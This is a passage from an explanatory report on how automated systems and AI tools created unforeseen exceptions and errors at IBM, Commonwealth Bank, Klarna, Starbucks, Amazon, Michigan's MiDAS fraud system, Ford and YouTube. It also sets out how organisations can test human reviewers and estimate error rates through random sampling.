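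IBM did have trouble with exceptions several years earlier. In 2018 it shut down the HR phone line and email address for all 350,000 employees overnight, and took away first-line managers' access to dedicated HR staff. It wanted to force people to use AskHR. Nickle LaMoreaux, who heads HR at IBM, writes in *The CHRO's guide to AI in HR* that satisfaction with HR, on a scale from −100 to +100, fell from +19 to −35 and only began to recover 18 months later. The company had expected a drop and decided to continue despite it, LaMoreaux writes.

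The score has since reached +74. IBM's *AskHR* attributes this partly to more automation and partly to changes that let managers reach a live expert faster. IBM improved human support without restoring the old arrangement, and it now advises others to "pilot and iterate". The 2018 problem was visible mainly to employees who needed a person and could no longer reach one. IBM has not published how many such requests there were or how long they took, so it is impossible to tell whether IBM had miscounted them.

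Other IBM figures are consistent with the arithmetic above. Support tickets have fallen by 75% since 2016, and HR's operating costs fell by 40% over four years, partly because of AskHR. Both reductions are well below 94%, though they cover different periods and measure different things. IBM has continued to automate, and in 2025 it made AskHR the entry point for all HR transactions.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

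Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced in July 2025 that it no longer needed 45 customer service employees. The bank said its new voice bot had reduced call volumes by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro.

Even if that figure was right, it doesn't seem to justify 45 job cuts. If a call takes ten minutes of an employee's time, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, or roughly nine full-time jobs at 38 hours a week. The calls would have filled 45 full-time jobs only if each had taken about 51 minutes. Some of the 45 may have worked part-time, and staff are not on the phone all day, but these are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. The bank may have had other reasons for cutting 45 jobs.

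The employees disputed that calls had fallen. Their union, the Finance Sector Union, says in *WIN* that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phone. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs had not been redundant. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to another job in the bank or take the redundancy payment.

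Quartz reports that the voice bot could not handle the workload and caused a surge in calls. The bank did not mention this in its statement. According to the union, management admitted only that it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. The bot may well have taken 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more for some other reason, which would have left staff with 1,000 more than before. To plan its staffing, the bank needed to know how many calls still reached a person and how long they took.

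According to the union, the bank underestimated the work left for people because it assumed that a rise in calls would soon end. Information Age puts the bank's contact-centre staff at 2,400, so the 45 jobs were about 2% of the total, and a 2% rise in calls across the contact centres would have cancelled out the saving. Employees noticed the mistake first because they were taking the calls.

After withdrawing these cuts, the bank continued to cut jobs and planned to use AI more widely. In February 2026 Commonwealth Bank (2026) announced an A$90 million programme to help employees build skills and find new jobs. In July it was preparing to extend an AI agent that directs customers to the right support beyond its retail bank, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. By September the union had counted more than 1,000 job cuts that year, according to Information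 Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The bank replied that over 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles there. Many of the jobs were in technology, and the bank did not attribute the September cuts to AI alone. MPs were due to question the heads of Australia's four largest banks over two days in mid-November, with AI and job losses high on the agenda, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

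### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. Finextra reported that the company had also reduced its workforce from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year by not replacing people who left. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service and that the result was "lower quality".

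Klarna was testing a group of remote workers who could log in when needed, and hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents it already used, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. It had therefore never stopped using human agents. Information Age later described Klarna as having rehired some of the customer service staff it had replaced with chatbots, but Klarna's own plan was more limited. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "very much still AI-first" and that, apart from the remote freelancers, it was still not replacing employees who left. CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* treats the change as an adjustment.

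Klarna has not published an exception rate or said how long the difficult enquiries took. Siemiatkowski complained about quality, which a count of automated conversations does not measure. If a customer gets a poor answer and gives up, the conversation looks settled in Klarna's statistics, and only the customer knows it was an exception. Klarna could find such cases by having experienced agents review a random sample of closed conversations.

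In the same interview, Siemiatkowski promised that there would be "always a human if you want". He later called human customer service "a VIP thing", according to ITPro. These two policies could leave very different customers without help, because an ordinary customer's disputed refund needs a person as much as a wealthy customer's does. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, so the company was automating more work than before the change.

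### Starbucks's stock counts

Starbucks introduced an app called Automated Counting in its North American shops in September 2025 and withdrew it in May 2026. The app used a tablet's cameras and laser sensor to count milk, syrups and other drink ingredients. *Why Starbucks Was Right to Pull the Plug on Its AI Inventory* (Stone, 2026) reports that it was in more than 11,000 shops. The Next Web's *Starbucks pulls its AI inventory tool nine months in* reports that a company memo told staff to count these items the same way as the rest of the stock, which meant by hand.

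PYMNTS's *Starbucks Scraps AI Inventory Tool After Counting Errors* reports that the supplier, NomadGo, had advertised 99% accuracy and counts up to eight times faster than manual ones. NomadGo also said that restaurants using its technology had counted more than 186 million items in over 11,000 locations in 2025. That is about 17,000 items per location. If 99% accuracy means that one item in 100 is miscounted, each location would have had about 170 miscounted items that year on average, even if the app had worked as advertised.

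Employees described much worse results. Reuters had reported in February that the app often miscounted or mislabelled items and sometimes missed bottles on the shelf. *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Washington state, who said the app "got less accurate over time". Shops had to rearrange their storage for the app, and if it overcounted a product, they received too little of it.

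The app produces a number even when it has missed a bottle, so errors like these do not show up as unresolved cases, and employees can find them only by counting again. At the advertised speed, a scan takes an eighth of the time of a manual count. If employees then recount everything, they spend 12.5% more time than before the automation. If they recount only half the shelves, they still save more than a third of the time. On the supplier's figures, rechecking alone would cancel out the time saved only if employees recounted about seven-eighths of the shelves. This comparison leaves out the added costs of wrong deliveries and rearranged storage.

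Starbucks has not published an error rate. Its spokesperson told Fortune that the company tests ideas, listens to employees and makes changes to provide a more consistent experience. Rogelberg presents the withdrawal as a response to miscounts and slower work, which fits the employees' accounts but goes further than the company's statement. By the employees' accounts, the exceptions took more work than expected and were visible mostly to shop staff, while customers would have noticed only a missing ingredient. Starbucks kept its other AI tools, including one that sets the order in which baristas make drinks.

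### Amazon's checkout-free shops

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to record what shoppers take from the shelves and charges them after they leave. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* cites a report by the news site The Information that more than 1,000 remote workers labelled video for training and reviewed cases where the system had failed. In mid-2022 the system reportedly required about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, compared with a target of 20 to 50.

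If this is right, Amazon needed 14 to 35 times as many reviews as it was aiming for. One sale can need several reviews, so people may have checked fewer than 70% of sales.

Amazon (2024) disputes the report, saying that the system does not rely on people watching from afar and that its algorithms generate receipts without staff viewing live video. An Amazon executive told Axios (*Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out*, 2024) that it was "completely not true" that reviewers in India watched live shoppers. But Amazon also says that its employees label real shopping data to improve the system, and that human reviewers are common wherever accuracy matters. In its reply, Amazon does not say how many reviews people carry out. Its denial about live video also leaves open whether staff checked recordings of difficult sales afterwards.

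The number of staff needed for reviews depends on what the reviews are for. If a person has to correct a receipt before the customer is charged, the sale is an exception, and this work grows with the number of sales. Labelling old recordings to train the model is a development cost, which may fall as the model improves. It is unclear from the reported 700 how much of the work was of each kind. To the extent that reviewers were correcting receipts, exceptions cost far more than planned, and customers would have had little reason to notice.

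The exception rate also depends on what people buy. Suppose each item has a 2% chance of needing a human check, independently of the others. The chance that a sale needs at least one check is then:

3 items: 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6%

40 items: 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

A trial in a small convenience shop would therefore greatly underestimate how much work people would have to do in a supermarket, even if the system recognised items equally well in both. In 2024 Amazon began to expand the use of smart trolleys in place of Just Walk Out in its larger Fresh shops, saying that customers doing a big weekly shop wanted to see a running total.

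In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close its remaining 15 Go and 57 Fresh shops, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon said the shops did not have the right "economic model" for large-scale expansion and did not mention human reviews. It still sells Just Walk Out, its checkout technology, which had grown from over 140 third-party locations in April 2024 to more than 360. The closures are poor evidence that the technology failed, though the cost of reviews could have been part of the shops' economic problem.

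### Surveys of employers who regret job cuts

Two surveys by companies with a commercial interest in the subject suggest that such reversals are common. Robert Half, a staffing firm, found that nearly one in three US hiring managers had cut a position because of AI and later brought someone back for the same or a comparable role. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, found that 39% of business leaders had eliminated jobs as part of an AI rollout, and that 55% of those, or about 21% of all the leaders surveyed, later considered the cuts a mistake.

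These figures are from Quartz, which reports them alongside the reversals at IBM, Commonwealth Bank and Ford, where experienced engineers have returned to check quality. Quartz took the Orgvue results from CNBC and gives no sample size or question wording for either survey.

It is also unclear whether Robert Half's figure covers all hiring managers or only those who had cut a position. If it covers all of them, it is surprisingly high. Assuming 39% had made cuts, as in Orgvue's survey, about four in five of those would have rehired, although only 55% in Orgvue's survey regretted the decision. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of employers.

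Neither result shows that exceptions caused the reversals. Quartz notes that some companies blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons. If such a company later hires people back, it may have underestimated how many staff it needed without having automated their work.

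## Making human review catch errors

Reviewing the software's answers is harder than handling its exceptions, because a reviewer has to notice when an answer is wrong, while an employee who receives an exception already knows that the software could not settle it. Organisations often add this kind of review after a rollback, as Michigan did in 2015 with its system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud. Michigan then re-examined more than 60,000 old fraud findings and had to reverse many of them, including many of the thousands in which staff had taken part.

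### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing the system, called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), in 2011. The company FAST Enterprises built it, and the consultancy CSG Government Solutions advised the agency and managed the project. The agency's invitation to bidders asked for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". From October 2013 a case could run from suspicion to penalty as follows:

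1. The software compared benefit claims with employers' wage records. If it had only a quarterly total, it spread the wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter.
2. If the result conflicted with the claimant's own reports, the software sent a multiple-choice questionnaire.
3. If the claimant did not return the questionnaire, or ticked certain answers, the software recorded a finding of fraud.
4. The agency ended any current benefits and demanded the supposed overpayment back, with interest and a penalty that could be four times as large.
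5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the agency began to collect the money, including from wages and tax refunds.

The account of steps 2 and 3 comes from a summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The fourfold penalty comes from the court's earlier ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). With that penalty, a supposed overpayment of $4,000 becomes a demand for $20,000 before interest.

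MiDAS averaged wages over a quarter, the same mistake Robodebt made over a year. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and claimed benefits for the other eight appeared to have hidden $500 in each of those eight weeks. MiDAS also inferred intent from a ticked box or a failure to reply, although an overpayment is fraud only if the claimant meant to mislead the agency.

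People often had innocent reasons for not responding. Teddy Broe had stopped using his online account with the agency because he no longer received benefits, but the agency sent its notices there. He learned too late that the agency was demanding more than $8,000, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency seized his tax refund anyway. The agency cleared both men in autumn 2015 and returned their money.

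In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the questionnaire did not adequately inform claimants that the agency suspected them of fraud. CSG had recommended mentioning fraud in the title and stating the amounts at stake. The agency ignored that advice but adopted CSG's recommendation to spread earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied better figures. The software may also have lacked information that the agency already held. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major fault in importing data into the $47 million system.

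Many people worked on these cases but could not correct them. The head of collections testified that she had no power to stop a collection. When claimants called her unit to dispute a finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the software's rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded".

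The agency's director switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The US Department of Labor told her the next month that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings, and that the agency must investigate fully and let the claimant respond before finding fraud. She replied that staff had found no such limit in the federal rules. The department formally ruled against the agency in November.

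By then the state had a financial interest in the findings. A fund that held penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

### The re-examined findings

The agency published results in stages. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) gives the first batch, which covered findings made by the software alone. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the second, which covered cases with some staff involvement. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives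 the final totals, and the counts marked "about" are calculated from its percentages.

| Fraud findings | Re-examined | Reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone, first batch (December 2016) | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Staff involved, first batch (May 2017) | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Software alone, final (August 2017) | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Staff involved, final (August 2017) | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
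| All, final (August 2017) | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

The 93% figure that became famous as MiDAS's error rate covers only the first batch. If the final total includes all of that batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the other computer-made findings. The agency also seems to have changed how it divided cases between the groups, since in May it had put about 28,000 cases in the group with staff involvement.

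These figures do not measure the share of people who owed nothing. The agency said in August that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The number of victims is also easy to overstate. Carr writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. In early 2017, the agency had used that number for everyone whose case it was reviewing, including people whose fraud it later confirmed. Its final count of 49,910 people also included those with confirmed fraud.

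The totals leave out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. Some appellants had waited a long time because the judges' backlog passed 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a state audit reported by FOX 17 (2016).

The agency refunded $20.8 million after the review. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle Bauserman's lawsuit, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024. It covers about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. Most of the people accused could not share in it, because only those whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015 met the filing deadline (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022). The agency's supervisors paid nothing in the federal case, where the Sixth Circuit ruled in 2023 that the claimants had not shown a violation of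 clearly established law.

### Why 85% and 44% do not measure the value of review

The difference between the two groups does not show that staff involvement halved the error rate, because the agency did not assign cases to the groups at random. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the second group involved contact with the claimant as well as work by staff. The first group would therefore have contained more people who never saw the questionnaire and whom the software had judged on their failure to reply. The first group's reversal rate could have been higher even if the staff had approved every accusation that reached them.

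A reversal could also mean only that the agency lacked proof. In 72% of the reversals in the May batch, or about 4,950 cases, the original finding rested on wages averaged over a quarter, which the Department of Labor had since disallowed as proof that a claimant worked in a particular week. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers did not. Some of the claimants may have hidden earnings, but the agency could not prove it. It was right to reverse those findings, since nobody should pay a fraud penalty without proof, but the reversal rate therefore combines unproven accusations with false ones.

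The agency re-examined only findings that had led to a penalty, so its figures leave out any accusations that reviewers had dropped and can't show how many errors they caught. Suppose one office's software makes 1,000 accusations, 700 of them false, and its reviewers drop 400 of the false ones, or 57%. They confirm the other 600, half of which are false, so a later re-examination reverses 50%. If a second office starts with 1,000 accusations, 500 of them false, and its reviewers confirm them all, the later reversal rate is also 50%, even though those reviewers caught no errors.

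An agency can measure the effect of review by randomly choosing which accusations go to reviewers, withholding all penalties, and having independent experts decide a sample of both the reviewed and unreviewed cases. The sample has to include accusations that reviewers dropped.

The 72% is more informative than either overall rate because it shows an error that staff repeated. They had the same quarterly totals as the software and applied the same policy, so they could check a file carefully and still get the wrong result.

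### Evidence, time and authority

A reviewer can only catch an error with information that the software did not use. In Michigan, this was mainly the claimant's weekly wages and explanation. Of the May reversals, 15% resulted from new information that staff got by contacting the claimant, and another 7.5% from information that had arrived after the original decision and was already in the file. In a federal settlement in February 2017, the agency agreed to obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, to send fraud findings by post as well as email, and to delay collection during an appeal (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The wage records give a reviewer something to compare with the software's result.

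Gathering such evidence takes time. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases in about 22 months, or roughly 115 per working day. If a proper investigation takes two hours (an assumed figure), the agency needs about 30 full-time investigators. At five minutes per case, two people could handle the caseload, but they would have no time to phone an employer. A manager who sets the number of reviewers first therefore limits how thorough each review can be.

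Reviewers also need the authority to stop the penalty themselves, and overturning a case should not cause them more work or trouble than confirming it. A tired reviewer will confirm cases if that takes one click and every reversal requires a written justification. Reviewers also need a way to report a faulty rule, because overturning averaged findings one at a time would have left the averaging in place.

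### What experiments show about checking advice

Even people with the time and authority to overrule a recommendation tend to follow it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job applicants of different races with comparable CVs. With no advice, or with advice from an unbiased simulated AI, participants chose applicants from each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases.

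Training does not reliably prevent reviewers from missing AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, although all could also use conventional reference sources.

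Experienced reviewers catch more errors, but wrong suggestions can still mislead them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays, some with a wrong suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

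These tests used artificial cases, in which nobody would suffer from a mistake. One field study was more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had made the software display some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, while Michigan's staff often lacked such information.

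The order of work matters too. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several ways of presenting AI suggestions to 199 people. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to make their own decision first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it than when they simply received it with an explanation. They also liked these three designs less. An agency could have investigators record a provisional decision from the evidence before they see the software's conclusion, though they may well complain that this is slower.

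### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can plant errors to measure how well its own reviewers perform, which it cannot learn from these experiments. A supervisor takes closed cases with known correct results, changes the software's recommendation in some of them and mixes the cases into the normal queue. The supervisor removes them before any decision takes effect. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage.

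The test also needs cases where the software is right, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Suppose a team reviews 50 false accusations and 50 sound ones, and overturns 40 of the false ones and five of the sound ones. It catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound accusations. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 69% and 91%.

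Planting too many errors makes reviewers seem better at catching them than they are. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Errors are also rare for reviewers of a fairly accurate system. But if planted errors make up only 2% of the queue, a team has to review 2,500 cases to see 50 planted errors, so a small office may need months to measure its miss rate once.

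The expected answers for planted cases must come from the law, as with hand-worked test cases. If Michigan had graded planted cases against its own policy, staff who averaged wages would have passed.

### Green's objection to human oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that requiring it can do harm. Green cites research suggesting that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, since they often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Green argues that the policies nevertheless make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial software, because the promise of a human check reassures the public. They also let the agency and its supplier blame the employee who approved the decision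 when something goes wrong.

Green therefore wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to present evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, before they use it. The public and its representatives could then reject the proposal.

Investigators at the Michigan agency handled 22,589 fraud findings, and the agency later reversed 44% of them. A rule that an employee must take part in every fraud finding would have allowed many of these. While MiDAS was being developed, state law required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims, but the agency automated the findings anyway.

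One reply to Green is that the evidence on human performance is not uniform enough to support the argument. Allegheny County's call screeners did catch errors. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. This suggests that review is worth having if the reviewer has more information about the case than the software, which an agency can arrange by giving reviewers better evidence.

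Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that a person in the process may serve purposes other than correcting errors. Someone accused of fraud may have an interest in being heard by a person, and an official who signs the decision can be held responsible for it. Lawmakers should therefore state which purpose they intend, since an employee who can listen politely may have neither the time nor the information to correct errors.

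Green's alternative can also become a formality. The board that oversaw HMRC's use of travel data approved the scheme based on the results of a pilot, although HMRC had already decided to change the procedure used in it. Still, Green's demand for evidence is reasonable. An agency that promises human review should be able to say what share of planted errors its reviewers catch. If it can't, the promise should not count in the decision to launch.

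### Ford and the loss of experienced checkers

Review also depends on having people who can recognise a mistake, and the carmaker Ford had too few of them. According to Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra told reporters in June 2026 that the company had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, its head of hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly believed it could feed its design requirements to an AI and get a high-quality product.

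Over three years, Ford brought in experienced engineers. A spokesperson said there were more than 350 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*), while Ford's announcement put the number at roughly 300 (Ford, 2026). The engineers have no daily production duties and run compulsory weekly reviews to find weaknesses in a design before it reaches the factory. They also train younger colleagues and reprogram the AI tools.

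The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) notes that the 350 include people who were newly hired or promoted, so headlines about Ford rehiring the people it had replaced with AI overstate what happened. By its account, experienced staff left before anyone passed their knowledge on to the automated tools, and Poon was vague about why they left. Ford has cut about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020 but has not said that AI was the reason for these departures.

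Ford also kept its automated inspection. More than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants check details such as hose and electrical connections, and alert a worker who can fix the fault before the part moves on. The cameras can detect a hose that is not connected as the design requires, but not a design that puts the hose in a bad place. To find that kind of error, Ford needed someone who had seen earlier designs fail. Testing software against its business rules has the same limit, because it cannot reveal that the rules misread the law.

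How much the engineers achieved is uncertain. In the 2026 survey by the research firm J.D. Power, owners reported 152 problems per 100 new Fords in the first 90 days, 41 fewer than the year before, and Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands. But the largest improvement was in infotainment, and Ford attributes that improvement to better software. The company had also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its engineering, supply and manufacturing operations and begun working with suppliers earlier. By late June, it had issued 51 recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles. Many of these recalls concern cars designed years ago, so they are not yet evidence of whether the new reviews work.

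People who stay can also gradually lose their skill at checking. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. Organisations can guard against such a decline by regularly giving reviewers cases to decide without the software and comparing their results over time.

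## Finding errors in a running system

Reviewers miss some errors, and in many systems most decisions never reach a reviewer. An organisation has to find the remaining errors among decisions that have already taken effect. It can study appeals and complaints, check a random sample of decisions, or search the logs that the software keeps of each case.

Each source reveals different errors. The hypothetical benefits office wrongly stopped 100 payments because December wages arrived in January, and wrongly released 50 because earnings went unreported. Suppose the office now randomly picks 100 of the 400 stopped payments and 300 of the 9,400 released ones, and asks the claimants for payslips and bank statements. It also searches the wage records for people with two paydays in January and none in December.

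| Source | Wrong stops found (of 100) | Wrong releases found (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 60 | 0 |
| Random samples | about 25 | 1 or 2 |
| Log search for late wages | 100 | 0 |

The search finds every wrong stop, but only after someone has worked out that late wages are the cause. It cannot find the wrong releases, because the missing earnings are not in the wage records. Appeals don't reveal them either, because nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received. The samples find the fewest wrong stops, but they are the only method that lets the office estimate the total. For example, 25 errors in a sample of 100 stops suggest about 100 errors in all 400. Samples can also reveal unsuspected faults, provided the checker obtains evidence from outside the file.

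### Why appeals give the wrong rate

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions against people, 1% of those people appeal, and 90% of the appeals succeed. This confirms 90 errors. If the ten failed appeals were rightly rejected, the total number of errors could be anywhere from 90 to 9,990, because nobody has reviewed the other 9,900 cases.

A critic could overstate the error rate by quoting the 90% reversal rate, which covers only appealed decisions, and the organisation could understate it by quoting the 0.9% of all decisions it has had to correct, which leaves out errors that nobody appealed. To estimate the error rate, the organisation could check 300 randomly chosen cases from the 9,900 that were not appealed. If 15 of them (5%) are wrong, there are about 495 errors among the 9,900 and about 585 in total, or 5.9% of all decisions. Given sampling error, the total probably lies between 340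 and 830, which is still a wide range but much narrower than the one before the check.

Appeals are also a poor way to compare groups. Suppose two towns each have 100 wrong decisions. In one, an advice charity helps 40 people appeal, while in the other only five people appeal. The first town appears to have eight times as many errors. Comparisons over time have the same problem, because appeals may rise after a newspaper explains how to appeal and fall when the form gets longer. Recent reversal rates can also change as slower cases close, much as HMRC's monthly figures did.

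Complaints can still be the quickest warning, as they were in HMRC's child benefit scheme. They were less likely to reveal the unlawful benefit cancellations in Australia, because the people affected could not see that no official had considered whether to stop their payments.

### YouTube's automated removals in 2020

YouTube publishes quarterly figures on video removals and the appeals against them. When the pandemic began, it relied more on software to find and remove videos so that its human reviewers could stay at home. It chose to risk taking down acceptable videos rather than risk leaving up harmful ones. Later in 2020, it returned more of the work to human moderators.

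The second quarter was the first full quarter under the temporary arrangement, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). The removal figures below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The figures for appeals and second-quarter reinstatements come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the reversal rates come from Screen Rant. The other figures are calculated from these.

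| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals, as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated videos, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Appeals and removals both almost doubled, so the change in the reversal rate is better evidence of worse decisions than the rise in appeals. Suppose that 6.1 million of the second-quarter removals led to the same number of appeals and reinstatements as in the first quarter. The other 5.3 million then account for 159,000 appeals and about 120,000 reinstatements, a reversal rate of roughly 75%. On that assumption, the additional removals were much less reliable than the usual ones, at least among those that people appealed.

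Other factors could explain part of the increase. YouTube moved more staff to appeals, so reviewers may have reinstated videos they would previously have left down. The new arrangement also began before the end of March, so the first quarter is not a clean baseline. In June 2020, Google, which owns YouTube, began counting only appeals against video removals, so comparisons involving earlier quarters require the corrected totals.

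The error rate for all removals is still unknown. Appeals showed that at least 1.4% of the second-quarter removals were wrong, but the uploaders of about 11 million videos did not appeal. Many of them may have known that they had broken the rules, while others may have missed the removal or decided that an appeal wasn't worth the trouble. Moderators could have estimated the error rate by checking a random sample of 1,000 removals. If 10% of the sample had been wrong, the true rate would very likely have been between about 8% and 12%.

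These figures also leave out the harmful videos that the software correctly removed and those it left up, so they cannot show whether YouTube made the right choice in the spring or how much the moderators' return improved its decisions. To find out, YouTube would have needed samples of both removed and remaining videos from before and after the moderators returned.

### How many cases to check

A random sample gives every decision the same chance of selection. Suppose checkers examine 300 decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, each case would have a 99% chance of being correct, and the chance of such a clean result would be:

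0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or 4.9%

If the error rate were 1%, an organisation that checked 300 cases would find no errors only about 5% of the time, and at higher error rates this would be even less likely. If it finds none, it can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of cases checked gives the approximate limit, so 100 cases without an error give a limit of 3% and 1,000 give 0.3%.

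The limit rises quickly if the checkers do find errors:

| Errors found in 300 cases | Estimated error rate | Upper limit, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

An organisation that wants to allow for one error and still show an error rate below 1% needs to check about 475 cases. It should choose the number beforehand, because adding cases until the result looks good enough makes it easier to pass by luck.

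The number of cases checked matters far more than the share of all decisions they represent. A sample of 300 with no errors gives practically the same upper limit on the error rate for 10,000 decisions as for 10 million. The sample has to be random, so checkers cannot take the 300 most recent files or ask a manager to suggest some. The limit also assumes that checkers catch every error. If tests with planted errors show that they catch only 80%, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

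Each group that might fare worse needs its own sample. If a group accounts for 10% of decisions, a random sample of 300 contains about 30 of its cases. Finding no errors in those 30 shows only that the group's error rate is below about 10%. To show that it is below 1%, the organisation needs 300 cases from that group.

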